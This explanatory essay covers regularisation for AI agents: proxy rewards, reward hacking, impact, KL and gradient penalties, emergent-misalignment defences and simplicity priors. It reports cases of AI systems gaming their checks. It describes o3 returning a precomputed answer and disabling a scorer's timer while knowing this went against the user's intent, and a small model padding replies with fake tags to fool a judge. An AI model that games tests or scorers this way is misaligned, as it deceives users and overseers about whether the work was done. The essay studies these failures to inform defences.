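# Penalising an AI agent's actions and goals instead of its weights, and the preference for simple behaviour

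## Rewards, proxies and what a regulariser does

In machine learning, a regulariser is a term that engineers add to a system's training objective to penalise some solutions that would otherwise score well. Most regularisers act on the system's outputs or on its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A smaller body of work applies regularisers to agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. These regularisers penalise what the agent does, such as the changes it makes to its surroundings, or add a penalty to the goal itself, such as one for using energy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed an early version, an "impact regularizer". Researchers hope that an agent with a slightly wrong goal will do less damage if drastic or elaborate ways of reaching it are less rewarding.

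### A robot, a room and a vase

Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The state of the room at any moment includes where the robot is and whether the vase is still standing. The robot takes an action, such as a step forward, and the state changes. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses an action in each state. A program written by the designers issues numbers called rewards, and training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) adjusts the policy to make their total as large as possible. In this total, a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The discounted total is called the return.

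Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 10 points for reaching the far side. The straight route takes four steps and knocks the vase over on the second, while the detour takes six steps. The straight route returns 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 and the detour 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31, so training that works correctly favours the straight route, and the vase breaks. If the owner minds the breakage as much as a loss of 5 points, the straight route is worth only 6.56 − 5 × 0.9² = 2.51 to the owner, less than half the value of the detour. The owner's scoring is the true reward, and the designers' version, which leaves out the vase, is a proxy reward.

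The designers could protect this vase with a 5-point penalty, but rooms also contain electrical sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every possible disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test worlds for agents, similarly argues that lists of such penalties take a lot of work to write, fail easily and are unlikely to carry over to new settings.

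### Proxies and reward hacking

The same problem is worse for harder jobs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to balance factors such as arrival time, comfort and traffic law, many of which are hard to measure. Designers can write the formula by hand or have a program infer it from people's judgements, but either way the agent trains on a proxy for what the designers want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that people's judgements may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. Formulas learned from human data also often fail on behaviour unlike any in that data.

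Some proxies are harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no cleaning plan scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values these plans at 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if any such reversal is possible. The two routes past the vase are another such reversal.

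Their main theorem shows that, across the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy avoids reversals only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. They concede that this test is strict, because a proxy may fail it over a reversal that no actual training run would ever find.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. Amodei and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for tricks that subvert the designer's intent, such as a cleaning robot disabling its own vision so that it finds no mess. They class knocking over a vase as a side effect instead, but the broader definition covers both cases.

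METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a clear case of the trick kind in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked o3, a language model from OpenAI, to write a fast program for a numerical task. The program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out. It also disabled a mechanism that the scorer needed to measure the running time. The program therefore gave a correct answer in almost no time without solving the task. When METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, so ignorance of what people want cannot be the whole explanation. Although o3 receives no reward during such a test, METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded.

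The frequency of reward hacking depends heavily on the setting. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one suite of tasks, but in every run of one task from another suite, where the model could read the entire scoring function. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Such figures need careful interpretation. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models, and recommends that studies report whether a model could inspect the scoring code and how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit.

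### Overfitting and the penalty weight

An older and better understood version of this problem occurs in prediction. In supervised learning, engineers supply inputs with the right answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's errors on those examples.

Suppose the robot rolls at a steady 1 metre per second, so it covers x metres in x seconds. A poor sensor reports 1.5 metres after both one and two seconds. An engineer who does not know the speed fits the curve y = w₁x + w₂x² to these readings. With two weights, the curve can pass through both readings, and it does so only when w₁ = 2.25 and w₂ = −0.75, which makes the loss zero. But this curve predicts that the robot will be back at its starting point after three seconds and 3 metres behind it after four.

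This is overfitting. The curve has reproduced the sensor's errors as if they were part of the motion. Murray's (2018) course notes, *Linear regression, overfitting, and regularization*, give a purer case, in which the answers are random noise unrelated to the inputs. The best prediction is then zero everywhere. A model with many adjustable terms will still achieve a lower error than this prediction on its training examples, often with weights around a thousand, but a higher error on new ones.

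The large weights suggest a remedy. Instead of minimising the loss alone, training can minimise

loss + λ × penalty,

which the textbook section *Regularization* gives as the typical form. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, here w₁² + w₂². The penalty weight λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 1, the exact fit has a loss of 0 and a penalty of 5.63. A curve with w₁ = 0.50 and w₂ = 0.17 misses both readings and yet costs only 1.00 in total, the lowest figure that any curve of this form can reach.

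| Penalty weight λ | w₁ | w₂ | Squared error on the two readings | Prediction at 3 seconds (truth: 3 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 m |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | −0.36 | 0.12 | 1.30 m |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 3.00 m |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 2.50 m |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3.36 | 0.66 m |

The exact match at λ = 1 is a coincidence, but it is typical for predictions to get better and then worse as λ increases. As λ grows without limit, both weights approach zero and the curve approaches a flat line that doesn't depend on the data. The error on the readings increases at every step down the table, so the engineer can't use it to decide where to stop. Choosing λ by minimising the same total cost would always give λ = 0. Engineers instead choose λ by testing predictions on examples kept out of training.

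More data also reduces overfitting. As examples accumulate, their summed errors outweigh the regulariser's penalty, which then has little effect. A model's size, however, is a poor guide to how badly it will overfit. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, describe networks whose error on new examples falls, rises and then falls again as the number of weights increases. They found this pattern in machine translation and in image classification with some wrong labels.

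### From curves to agents

An agent that pursues a flawed goal to the extreme resembles a model that fits its training data too closely. In both cases, the measured objective differs from the intended one, and optimising hard for the first gives results that score well but fail at the second. The engineer wanted small errors at every instant but could measure them at only two. The robot's owner wanted the box moved and the vase left intact, but the program scored only whether the box arrived.

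Reward hacking can also develop in a similar way to overfitting. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then collapses as the proxy keeps rising, much as error on new data can grow while training error still falls. They also report that Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies for nine settings in 2022 and saw reward hacking in five.

What makes a regulariser attractive here is that it needs no list of faults. The sum of squared weights contains no information about which sensor reading was wrong, and it still pulled the curve towards the truth. A penalty on disturbance might protect the vase in the same way, without any mention of vases. Say the straight route causes 1.1 units of disturbance, for the vase and for a door that the robot nudges, while the detour causes 0.1, for the door alone. The routes now score 6.56 − 1.1λ and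 5.31 − 0.1λ, and standing still scores 0. Below a λ of about 1.25 the vase breaks. Above about 53 the robot never sets out. Anywhere between, it goes round. (Somebody still had to decide that a vase counts for ten times as much as a door, so the penalty is a proxy as well.)

A penalty aimed only at known tricks would not be this general. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also encourages the cheating that the monitor misses.

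The analogy is weaker when it comes to data. More readings would improve the robot's curve, because the sensor's errors would tend to average out. A million more crossings under the same reward would only confirm that the quickest route goes through the vase. Amodei and colleagues write that a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A reward formula learned from human judgements is a partial exception, because it is itself a prediction and can literally overfit. More judgements should then narrow part of the gap, though they will not correct a mistake that all the judges share.

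Choosing λ is harder for the same reason. The engineer with the curve can take a third reading to check a choice of λ, but the robot's designers would have to measure the true reward, which they often can't do or can do only occasionally.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure in place of a goal depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak case, where pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from one where it harms the goal. Long tails make harm more likely. A designer cannot use curve fitting to find out which case applies to a particular reward.

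Small weights help in fitting a curve because, as Murray points out, they stop the function from taking extreme values or changing very quickly, and real motion seldom does either. The claim that restrained behaviour is related to good behaviour in a similar way needs its own argument.

### How far one policy lies from another

Several penalties on agents charge for departures from a policy that people already consider acceptable, so they need a measure of the difference between two policies. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, it is

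KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes and the natural logarithm gives the answer in units called nats. Each term compares how likely P and Q make an outcome, and outcomes that P produces often weigh more.

Suppose that, just short of the vase, an old policy goes round with probability 0.9 and straight on with probability 0.1. After further training the robot does each half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the old is

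0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

If the new policy went straight on nine times in ten, the divergence would be 1.76. The divergence is zero for identical policies and is never negative. It isn't a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of the policies matters. In the original example, the divergence of the old policy from the new is 0.368. If the old policy never went straight on and the new one has any chance of doing so, the divergence of the new policy from the old is infinite.

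Laidlaw and colleagues note that developers commonly use this quantity as a penalty when they train language models on human feedback. The penalty's weight is usually written β. At a single decision like this one, the quantity compares only the probabilities of actions, so the robot's 0.511 nats would be the same if the straight route crossed bare floor.

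## Penalties on weights, outputs, actions and utilities compared

A penalty depends only on the quantities engineers include in it. These can be the network's weights, the probabilities it outputs, the events the agent's actions cause, or the goals the agent pursues or could still reach. The field has no settled names for these four kinds of penalty.

### Four kinds of penalty

A weight penalty is a function of the network's parameters, such as the sum of their squares or the distance between the weights before and after training. An engineer can compute either without running the network.

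An output penalty is a function of the probabilities that the network gives on a chosen set of inputs, regardless of what those outputs would cause. The KL divergence from an older policy is a common choice. Another is the entropy bonus, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over several actions and so penalises certainty. Computing an output penalty requires running the network, but not the robot.

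An action penalty is a function of what the agent does or of the situations that result, such as the number of turns it makes or the number of objects out of place when it finishes. Computing it requires running the robot or simulating it.

A utility penalty is either a deduction within the agent's goal, such as one point for every unit of energy used, or a measure of how the agent's actions change which goals remain achievable. In training, action and utility penalties may both be subtracted from the reward, but they measure different things. An action penalty on breakages reduces the reward when the agent breaks a vase, even if nobody will ever need the vase again, while a penalty on lost goals reduces it only if one of those goals required the vase.

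### The robot's weights and the robot's route

A very small network is enough to try all four penalties on the robot. When the robot is just short of the vase, a sensor sends the network the number 1. The network multiplies this by a weight u and then by a weight v to get z, and the robot goes round the vase with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With u = 1 and v = 2.2, the robot spares the vase with probability 0.9. With u = 100 and v = 0.022, the probability is the same, and the two networks agree on every other input too, because only the product of the weights matters. Yet the sum of squared weights is 5.84 in the first network and 10,000 in the second. In the second network, changing v by only 0.044, from 0.022 to −0.022, lowers the probability of sparing the vase from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing the sum of squares. Larger networks can also have different weights but the same outputs wherever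 a change of scale in one layer can cancel a change in the next.

The table lists the values of six penalties for each route, before multiplication by the penalty weight. In the top two rows, the robot takes the route nine times in ten, using the smaller weights. The other rows describe a single crossing.

| Penalty | Kind | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | Weight | 5.84 | 5.84 |
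| KL divergence from a policy that goes round nine times in ten | Output | 1.76 | 0 |
| Disturbance to objects | Action | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Number of turns | Action | 0 | 4 |
| Energy, at one unit per step | Utility | 4 | 6 |
| Lost value of a later job that needs the vase | Utility | 8 | 0 |

The straight route earns 1.25 points more than the detour, so a penalty protects the vase only if it takes at least 1.25 points more from the straight route. The sum of squares is the same for both routes. If training maximises the average reward minus λ times this sum, no value of λ makes the robot prefer the detour. It goes straight 91% of the time at λ = 0.05, and when λ is above about 0.16, both weights shrink to zero and it picks a route at random.

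The KL penalty protects the vase only because the older policy already went round it. Switching to the straight route nine times in ten would gain the robot 1.00 points on average before the penalty, and the penalty outweighs that gain for any β above 0.57. If the older policy had broken the vase nine times in ten, the same penalty would have penalised the robot for learning the detour.

The effect of an action or utility penalty depends on what it measures. Penalising turns or energy increases the straight route's lead. A penalty on disturbance saves the vase when λ exceeds 1.25. A penalty based on the later job does so when λ exceeds 0.16, but only if someone thought to include a job that needs a vase.

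### Weight change and behaviour change in trained networks

A network with two weights shows only that changes in weights need not correspond to changes in behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how closely the two correspond in trained networks. They wanted to predict forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns a new task.

Their most controlled experiment began with a small network trained to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. Networks could therefore get the same score while behaving quite differently. Some runs used supervised learning on one arbitrary set of correct labels, while others used reinforcement learning with a reward for any answer of the right parity. Afterwards the researchers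 measured how much worse each network had become at recognising clothes.

They fitted a curve relating forgetting to each candidate measure and reported R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. The KL divergence of the old policy from the new, measured on the digit task, gave an R² of 0.96, and the divergence in the opposite order gave 0.93. Three measures of weight change gave between 0.34 and 0.58, even though one of them emphasised the weights that mattered most for the old task. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and forgetting sometimes followed small ones.

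A count of changed weights can be misleading. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in their own runs and traced it to a number format so coarse that small updates were lost to rounding. With a finer format, the pattern disappeared, and the networks performed the same as those trained with the coarser one.

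A good fit doesn't prove that divergence causes forgetting, so the researchers tested this with an experiment. They worked out which set of perfect answers was closest to the original network's behaviour, then trained a network on those answers by supervised learning. It forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning does well because the network learns from its own answers. Suppose a network is shown a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. It answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.2 and an odd digit otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives probabilities of 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "2", a divergence of 0.22 nats from the original. A teacher who trains it to answer "2" every time moves it 1.61 nats for the same score. For right-or-wrong rewards, and under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning provably ends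 at the perfect policy nearest to the starting one.

In language models the fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation of the mechanism. Forgetting is also a different problem from reward hacking, since a network could keep every old skill and still learn to cheat at the new task. Their result makes divergence a good measure of how much behaviour has changed, but not of how bad it has become.

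### When an output is also an action

The robot's outputs and actions are easy to tell apart, because its network produces probabilities and then its wheels turn. They are harder to tell apart in a language model, because the text it produces is also its action.

Developers often train language models as if each exchange were a single decision. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole reply as one action, after which the episode ends. There is no later state for a penalty to measure. A penalty on the probabilities of replies therefore covers everything the agent does, so it is both an output penalty and an action penalty.

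This stops being true when a computer executes the reply. Suppose a model issues a command to delete a folder named "old". On one machine the folder is empty, and on another it holds the only copy of a company's accounts. If the model has read the same text in both cases, every output penalty is the same, but an action penalty that counts lost files is higher on the second machine.

Small differences also add up over a long job. Suppose a trusted model issues a risky command at 0.1% of steps and a newly trained one does so at 1%. The divergence of the new model from the old is 0.014 nats per step, much less than the 0.511 nats between the robot's old and new policies. But over 100 steps, the chance of at least one risky command is 63% for the new model, compared with 10% for the old. The divergence over the whole job is 1.4 nats, so an output penalty summed over every step would reflect the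 change, but it would be equally large if the command were a harmless misspelling.

Each command also changes what the model reads next, and may lead it into situations the trusted model never reached. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures, which cover both the situations an agent reaches and the actions it takes.

### Weight penalties that changed behaviour

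Experiments suggest that penalising an agent's weights can be useful, even though weights are such a poor guide to behaviour. In an early set of experiments, *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (2019), Liu, Li and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning had largely neglected the L2 penalty while the rest of the field used it routinely. They trained simulated bodies to hop, walk and run, using four algorithms on nine tasks with five runs each.

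The L2 penalty improved performance in 52.8% of the 36 combinations and the entropy bonus in 44.4%. A result counted as an improvement only if the average return minus one standard deviation beat the average without a penalty and passed a minimum level. By the corresponding test for harm, neither penalty ever made performance worse. With the A2C algorithm, however, the entropy bonus helped in more tasks (77.8%) than the L2 penalty (33.3%).

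The most striking result came from a simulated humanoid trained with the algorithm PPO, whose return was 3,485 without a penalty, 3,805 with the entropy bonus and 8,148 with the L2 penalty. The L2 penalty also increased the randomness of the policy's actions more than the entropy bonus did, although the L2 formula contains no action probabilities. Liu and colleagues suspect that small weights make the network less likely to overfit the limited set of situations it meets in training.

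These experiments used the same reward for training and for the final score, so they measure skill and cannot show that a weight penalty helps when the reward is wrong. If the reward left out the vase, a more skilful robot would find the straight route sooner.

Ackermann and colleagues test a weight penalty against reward hacking itself. Their penalty uses the gradient, which is the list of slopes showing how fast the average proxy reward would change if each weight changed slightly. Training maximises

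average proxy reward − λ × (sum of the squared slopes).

This is a weight penalty in a broader sense than the L2 penalty, since calculating the slopes also takes sampled replies and their rewards.

The penalty discourages sharp peaks. For example, the proxy reward might have two peaks as a single weight varies, one following 10 − 100d² and the other 9 − d², where d is the distance from the top. At d = 0.1 the rewards are 9.00 and 8.99, but the slopes are 20 and 0.2. Subtracting λ times the squared slope, with λ = 0.01, leaves 5.00 and 8.99, so the broad peak scores higher. The slope is zero at the exact top of either peak, so the penalty acts during the climb and whenever randomness in training pushes the weights off the top.

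In practice, the program calculates the slopes, moves the weights a tiny step along them and calculates the slopes again. The difference between the two sets of slopes shows how to change the weights to make the slopes smaller. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised the time for each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

### From flat peaks to accurate proxies

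Ackermann and colleagues argue in three steps that the proxy should be more accurate on a flat peak. First, penalising the slopes steers training towards peaks where a small change in the weights loses little reward. Second, small changes in the weights produce small changes in the actions, so on such a peak two similar actions that the policy might take will seldom have very different proxy scores. Third, they assume that the true reward changes only gradually between similar actions, so any big jump in the proxy between them must be an error. A policy on a flat peak therefore encounters few of these errors.

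They attach a formula to the last step. Let K be the size of jump in the proxy that counts as too big, D the most that the true reward can differ between similar actions, and P the share of action pairs with such a jump. The proxy's loss in predicting which of two replies people prefer then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 × (σ(K) − σ(D))² × P,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and K is larger than D. If K is 3, D is 0.1 and one pair in ten has such a jump, the excess is at least 0.037.

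The argument shows that jumps imply errors, but not the reverse. Ackermann and colleagues admit that their penalty could lead training to a peak that is flat but wrong. They did not see this happen, but the robot's reward would be an example. A path a few centimetres to the left still goes through the vase and scores 6.56, so that part of the proxy is flat.

The proof also assumes that actions lie on a continuous scale and vary randomly along a bell curve, but text is made of discrete symbols. Even the assumption of gradual change is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

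The comparison therefore has to rely mostly on the experiments. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the score is how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score is accuracy on new problems. The reward on GSM8K came either from a fixed rule or from a small language model that was given the correct answer and rated each reply from 1 to 5. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

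| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Without a penalty, the larger model trained by the judge ended up far worse at mathematics than when it started. The smaller one learned to fill its replies with unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags, which raised the judge's scores as accuracy fell. Under the fixed rule, which is harder to fool, the choice of penalty changed the larger model's results by only a few points. The smaller model did about 8 points worse with the KL penalty than with none, and about 4 points better with the gradient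 penalty.

The gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty is less certain than it looks in the table. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty on AlpacaFarm, but on GSM8K they carried over conservative values without tuning them. The gradient penalty also ran at a higher learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The 1.5B results on GSM8K come from single runs. But the 0.5B figures average three runs, and the 17-point gap with the judge is several times the variation between runs.

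### Defences against emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares defences that a company could apply when customers train its models on their own data. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security.

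The KL penalty in this study is purely an output penalty, because it compares probabilities on the customer's texts rather than on the model's own replies. The LDIFS method instead penalises changes in the signals passed between the network's layers, so it falls between a weight penalty and an output penalty.

The other three defences work without a penalty. Persona vectors add an "evil" signal inside the network during training, so the weights don't have to change to supply it. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The last defence mixes in 5% ordinary helpful examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predict them much worse than an aligned model does.

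In the table, the two misalignment columns show averages over the four subjects. The last column shows accuracy on a harmless task, algebra with the meanings of the usual operators swapped.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Swapped-operator algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
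| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| Selected helpful examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% |

(A high figure in the middle column counts as a success here, since it means that the model could still learn what the customer's data taught.)

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by at least 90% in every subject, while LDIFS had almost no effect. But the KL penalty also prevented the model from learning the new algebra at all, because it penalises any large departure from the old behaviour, such as using a plus sign to mean something else. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the model did slightly better with the KL penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%). Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would interfere with learning in practice. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

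They did not test a plain weight penalty, but they cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become harmful in general than to become harmful in only one subject. A penalty on weight change could therefore favour the more dangerous result.

### What a penalty can name

Kaczér and colleagues judge the selected examples best overall, and those examples contain information that the KL penalty lacks about which behaviour is good. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a guarantee requires such information. They study training in which an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones.

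If the correct answers and the wrongly accepted ones swapped places, the checker's verdicts and all records of the training would stay the same. Any adjustment based on those records that reduced wrong answers in one case would therefore reduce correct answers in the other. So a regulariser that uses only the policy and the checker, such as a weight penalty or a KL penalty, cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

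The robot could have either of two owners. One cares about the vase. The other doesn't, but hates wheel marks on the rug that the detour crosses. Both use the same program, so the robot receives the same rewards with either owner, and no penalty on its weights could suit them both.

Moya and colleagues also report a small simulation in which the probability of accepted errors rose under gradient regularisation. This doesn't contradict the GSM8K results, because a method can help in many cases without being guaranteed to help in all of them. A penalty on steep slopes should help most where the errors lie on sharp peaks.

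Direct information about correctness helped much more in their test on a language model. The model had to replace digits according to a rule, and the checker tested only the last two. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but accuracy was only 2.2%. When the researchers had a quarter of the accepted answers audited and used the results to correct the training, accuracy reached 95.2%.

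Designers can use action and utility penalties to supply such information. They can penalise breakages or deleted files, but the penalty can only be as good as their judgement of what to fear, as the penalty for turning showed. A weight penalty has no term for a vase or a file. It can still improve behaviour when the bad behaviour depends on sharp peaks or overfitted weights, as it seems to have done with the judge on GSM8K. Driving through the vase depends on neither, so the robot's designers would have to penalise the breakage, or something that reliably goes with it.

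## Is there a reason to prefer simple policies?

A designer who can't list everything worth protecting could penalise complexity instead, in the hope that a policy with a short description has less room for strange tricks. Scientists have long used a similar preference, Occam's razor, to choose between explanations. There is a clear argument for preferring simple beliefs, but it is much less clear that the argument also applies to behaviour.

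### Short codes for likely explanations

Suppose the robot often arrives late. The cause is a weak battery half the time, a closed door a quarter of the time, and a worn wheel or a wet floor an eighth of the time each. An engineer logs these causes in binary digits, or bits, using the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 in that order. The codes take 1.75 bits on average, and the log can be read without gaps between them because no code is the start of another. Swapping the codes for the battery and the wet floor would raise the average to 2.5 bits.

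Only a few causes can have short codes, because a code of L bits uses up 2⁻ᴸ of a fixed budget of 1. The one-digit code for the battery takes half of that budget. Probabilities also add up to 1, and the log is shortest on average when each cause's share of the budget equals its probability, which gives a cause of probability p a code of log₂(1/p) bits. Reversing this, so that shorter descriptions count as more probable, suggests a rule for choosing beliefs called the minimum description length principle. Under this rule, the best hypothesis is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits that state the hypothesis and the bits that state the data with its help.

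So far this shows only that probable hypotheses should get short codes. Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, warns against using "simple" to mean merely "probable", which he calls trivial simplicity. If half the people in a town are men, it takes one bit of evidence to establish that a man committed a murder, whatever language is used to describe the hypothesis. Occam's razor is the stronger claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent standard are also more likely. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, there is no consensus on whether the justification for the razor is metaphysical, epistemic or pragmatic.

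### Expected utility has no fixed budget

In steps, the argument for beliefs is:

1. The probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to 1, so one can gain only if others lose.
2. Short codes are limited in the same way.
3. Descriptions are shortest on average when likely hypotheses have the short codes.
4. In a language that suits the world, a short description is therefore a sign of a probable hypothesis.

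A parallel argument for policies, sometimes known as an instrumental Occam's razor, would replace probability with expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of a policy's possible results, weighted by how likely they are. The argument fails at step 1 because raising one policy's expected utility doesn't lower any other's. If the engineer finds that the detour takes five steps instead of six, its return rises from 5.31 to 5.90, and the straight route is still worth 6.56. Expected utility therefore has no fixed total to match with the limited supply of short codes.

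Standard decision theory doesn't supply a reason to prefer simple policies, because it ranks policies by expected utility alone. A robot could store its policy as a table with 10,000 entries or as the single rule "go round anything breakable". If both produce the same actions, they have the same expected utility. A reason to prefer the short rule has to come from elsewhere, such as limits on computing power or errors in the estimates.

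### Simple beliefs, short searches and planning as inference

Simple policies may simply follow from simple beliefs. Let K stand for description length, M for a model of the world that includes its rewards, and π for the best policy in that model. Then

K(π) ≤ K(M) + c,

where c is the length of a program that finds the best policy for any model. A 300-bit map of the room and a 5,000-bit planning program give a policy of about 5,300 bits at most, even if writing out the policy in full would take a million entries. An agent that favours simple models, and acts on one drawn from its beliefs, will therefore tend to have simple policies too.

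This explains why simple policies are common among well-informed agents, but it isn't a reason to penalise complex policies. The planning program may also need too much computation to run. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but no computer can work out the best move in every position. An agent that can't run the planning program has to use a shortcut, and the length of the shortcut replaces c.

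The inequality holds even if the rewards in the model are wrong. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that policies that earn close to the maximum reward have short descriptions. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't rule out exploiting a wrong reward. For the robot, "head for the far side" is shorter than the same instruction with an exception for vases.

Another argument for preferring simple policies is that they take less time to find. Every extra bit in a policy's description doubles the number of possibilities. At a million checks a second, a computer could test every policy of up to 20 bits in about two seconds, but testing every policy of up to 60 bits would take about 73,000 years. If a problem has only complicated solutions, this method won't find one anyway, so little is lost by assuming that a simple one exists. This is a sensible reason to test short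 policies first, but the search stops at the first policy with a high enough score, and under the robot's reward that could easily be the policy of taking the straight route.

A planner can also treat its own future actions as unknowns. It builds a model of actions and results together, assumes the results will be good, and works out which actions are most probable given that assumption. This turns choosing an action into forming a belief, so a preference for simple beliefs applies to actions as well.

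Suppose the straight route takes 3 bits to describe and the detour takes 5, which gives them starting weights of 1/8 and 1/32. The straight route succeeds 90% of the time and the detour 95%. Assuming success, the straight route has a probability of 79%, even though it fails more often. With equal starting weights, the detour would be slightly ahead, at 51%. The preference for simplicity therefore changes which route is more probable, and nothing in the method justifies that preference. Planners of this kind may work well in practice, but their success is evidence for the whole method, not for the starting weights in particular.

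### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

A stronger argument starts from measurement error. Many training methods choose a policy by its score in a limited number of trials, much as curve fitting chooses weights by their errors on a limited number of readings. A policy can therefore get the highest score by luck.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose overestimate is zero on average.

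Suppose every policy is truly worth 0, and each trial adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single policy scores 0 on average, but the highest score averages 0.85 among three policies, 1.54 among ten and 3.24 among 1,000.

Suppose an engineer tests ten simple policies and 1,000 elaborate ones. If all are equally good, an elaborate policy gets the top score 99% of the time because there are more of them. If each simple policy is worth 1 point and the elaborate ones are worth nothing, an elaborate policy still gets the top score 85% of the time, and the engineer who picks it loses a point.

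The correction subtracts 1.70 (3.24 − 1.54) from the score of every elaborate policy. With this correction, each group wins about half the time when all the policies are worthless, and an elaborate policy wins only 7% of the time when the simple ones are worth a point more.

This penalty is naturally linked to description length. Naming one policy out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) standard deviations as an upper bound on the average highest score among n policies. L bits can name 2ᴸ policies, so the bound is about 1.18√L. For 10 bits it is 3.72, somewhat above the exact figure of 3.24. A designer could therefore penalise each policy roughly in proportion to the size of the noise times the square root of the policy's length.

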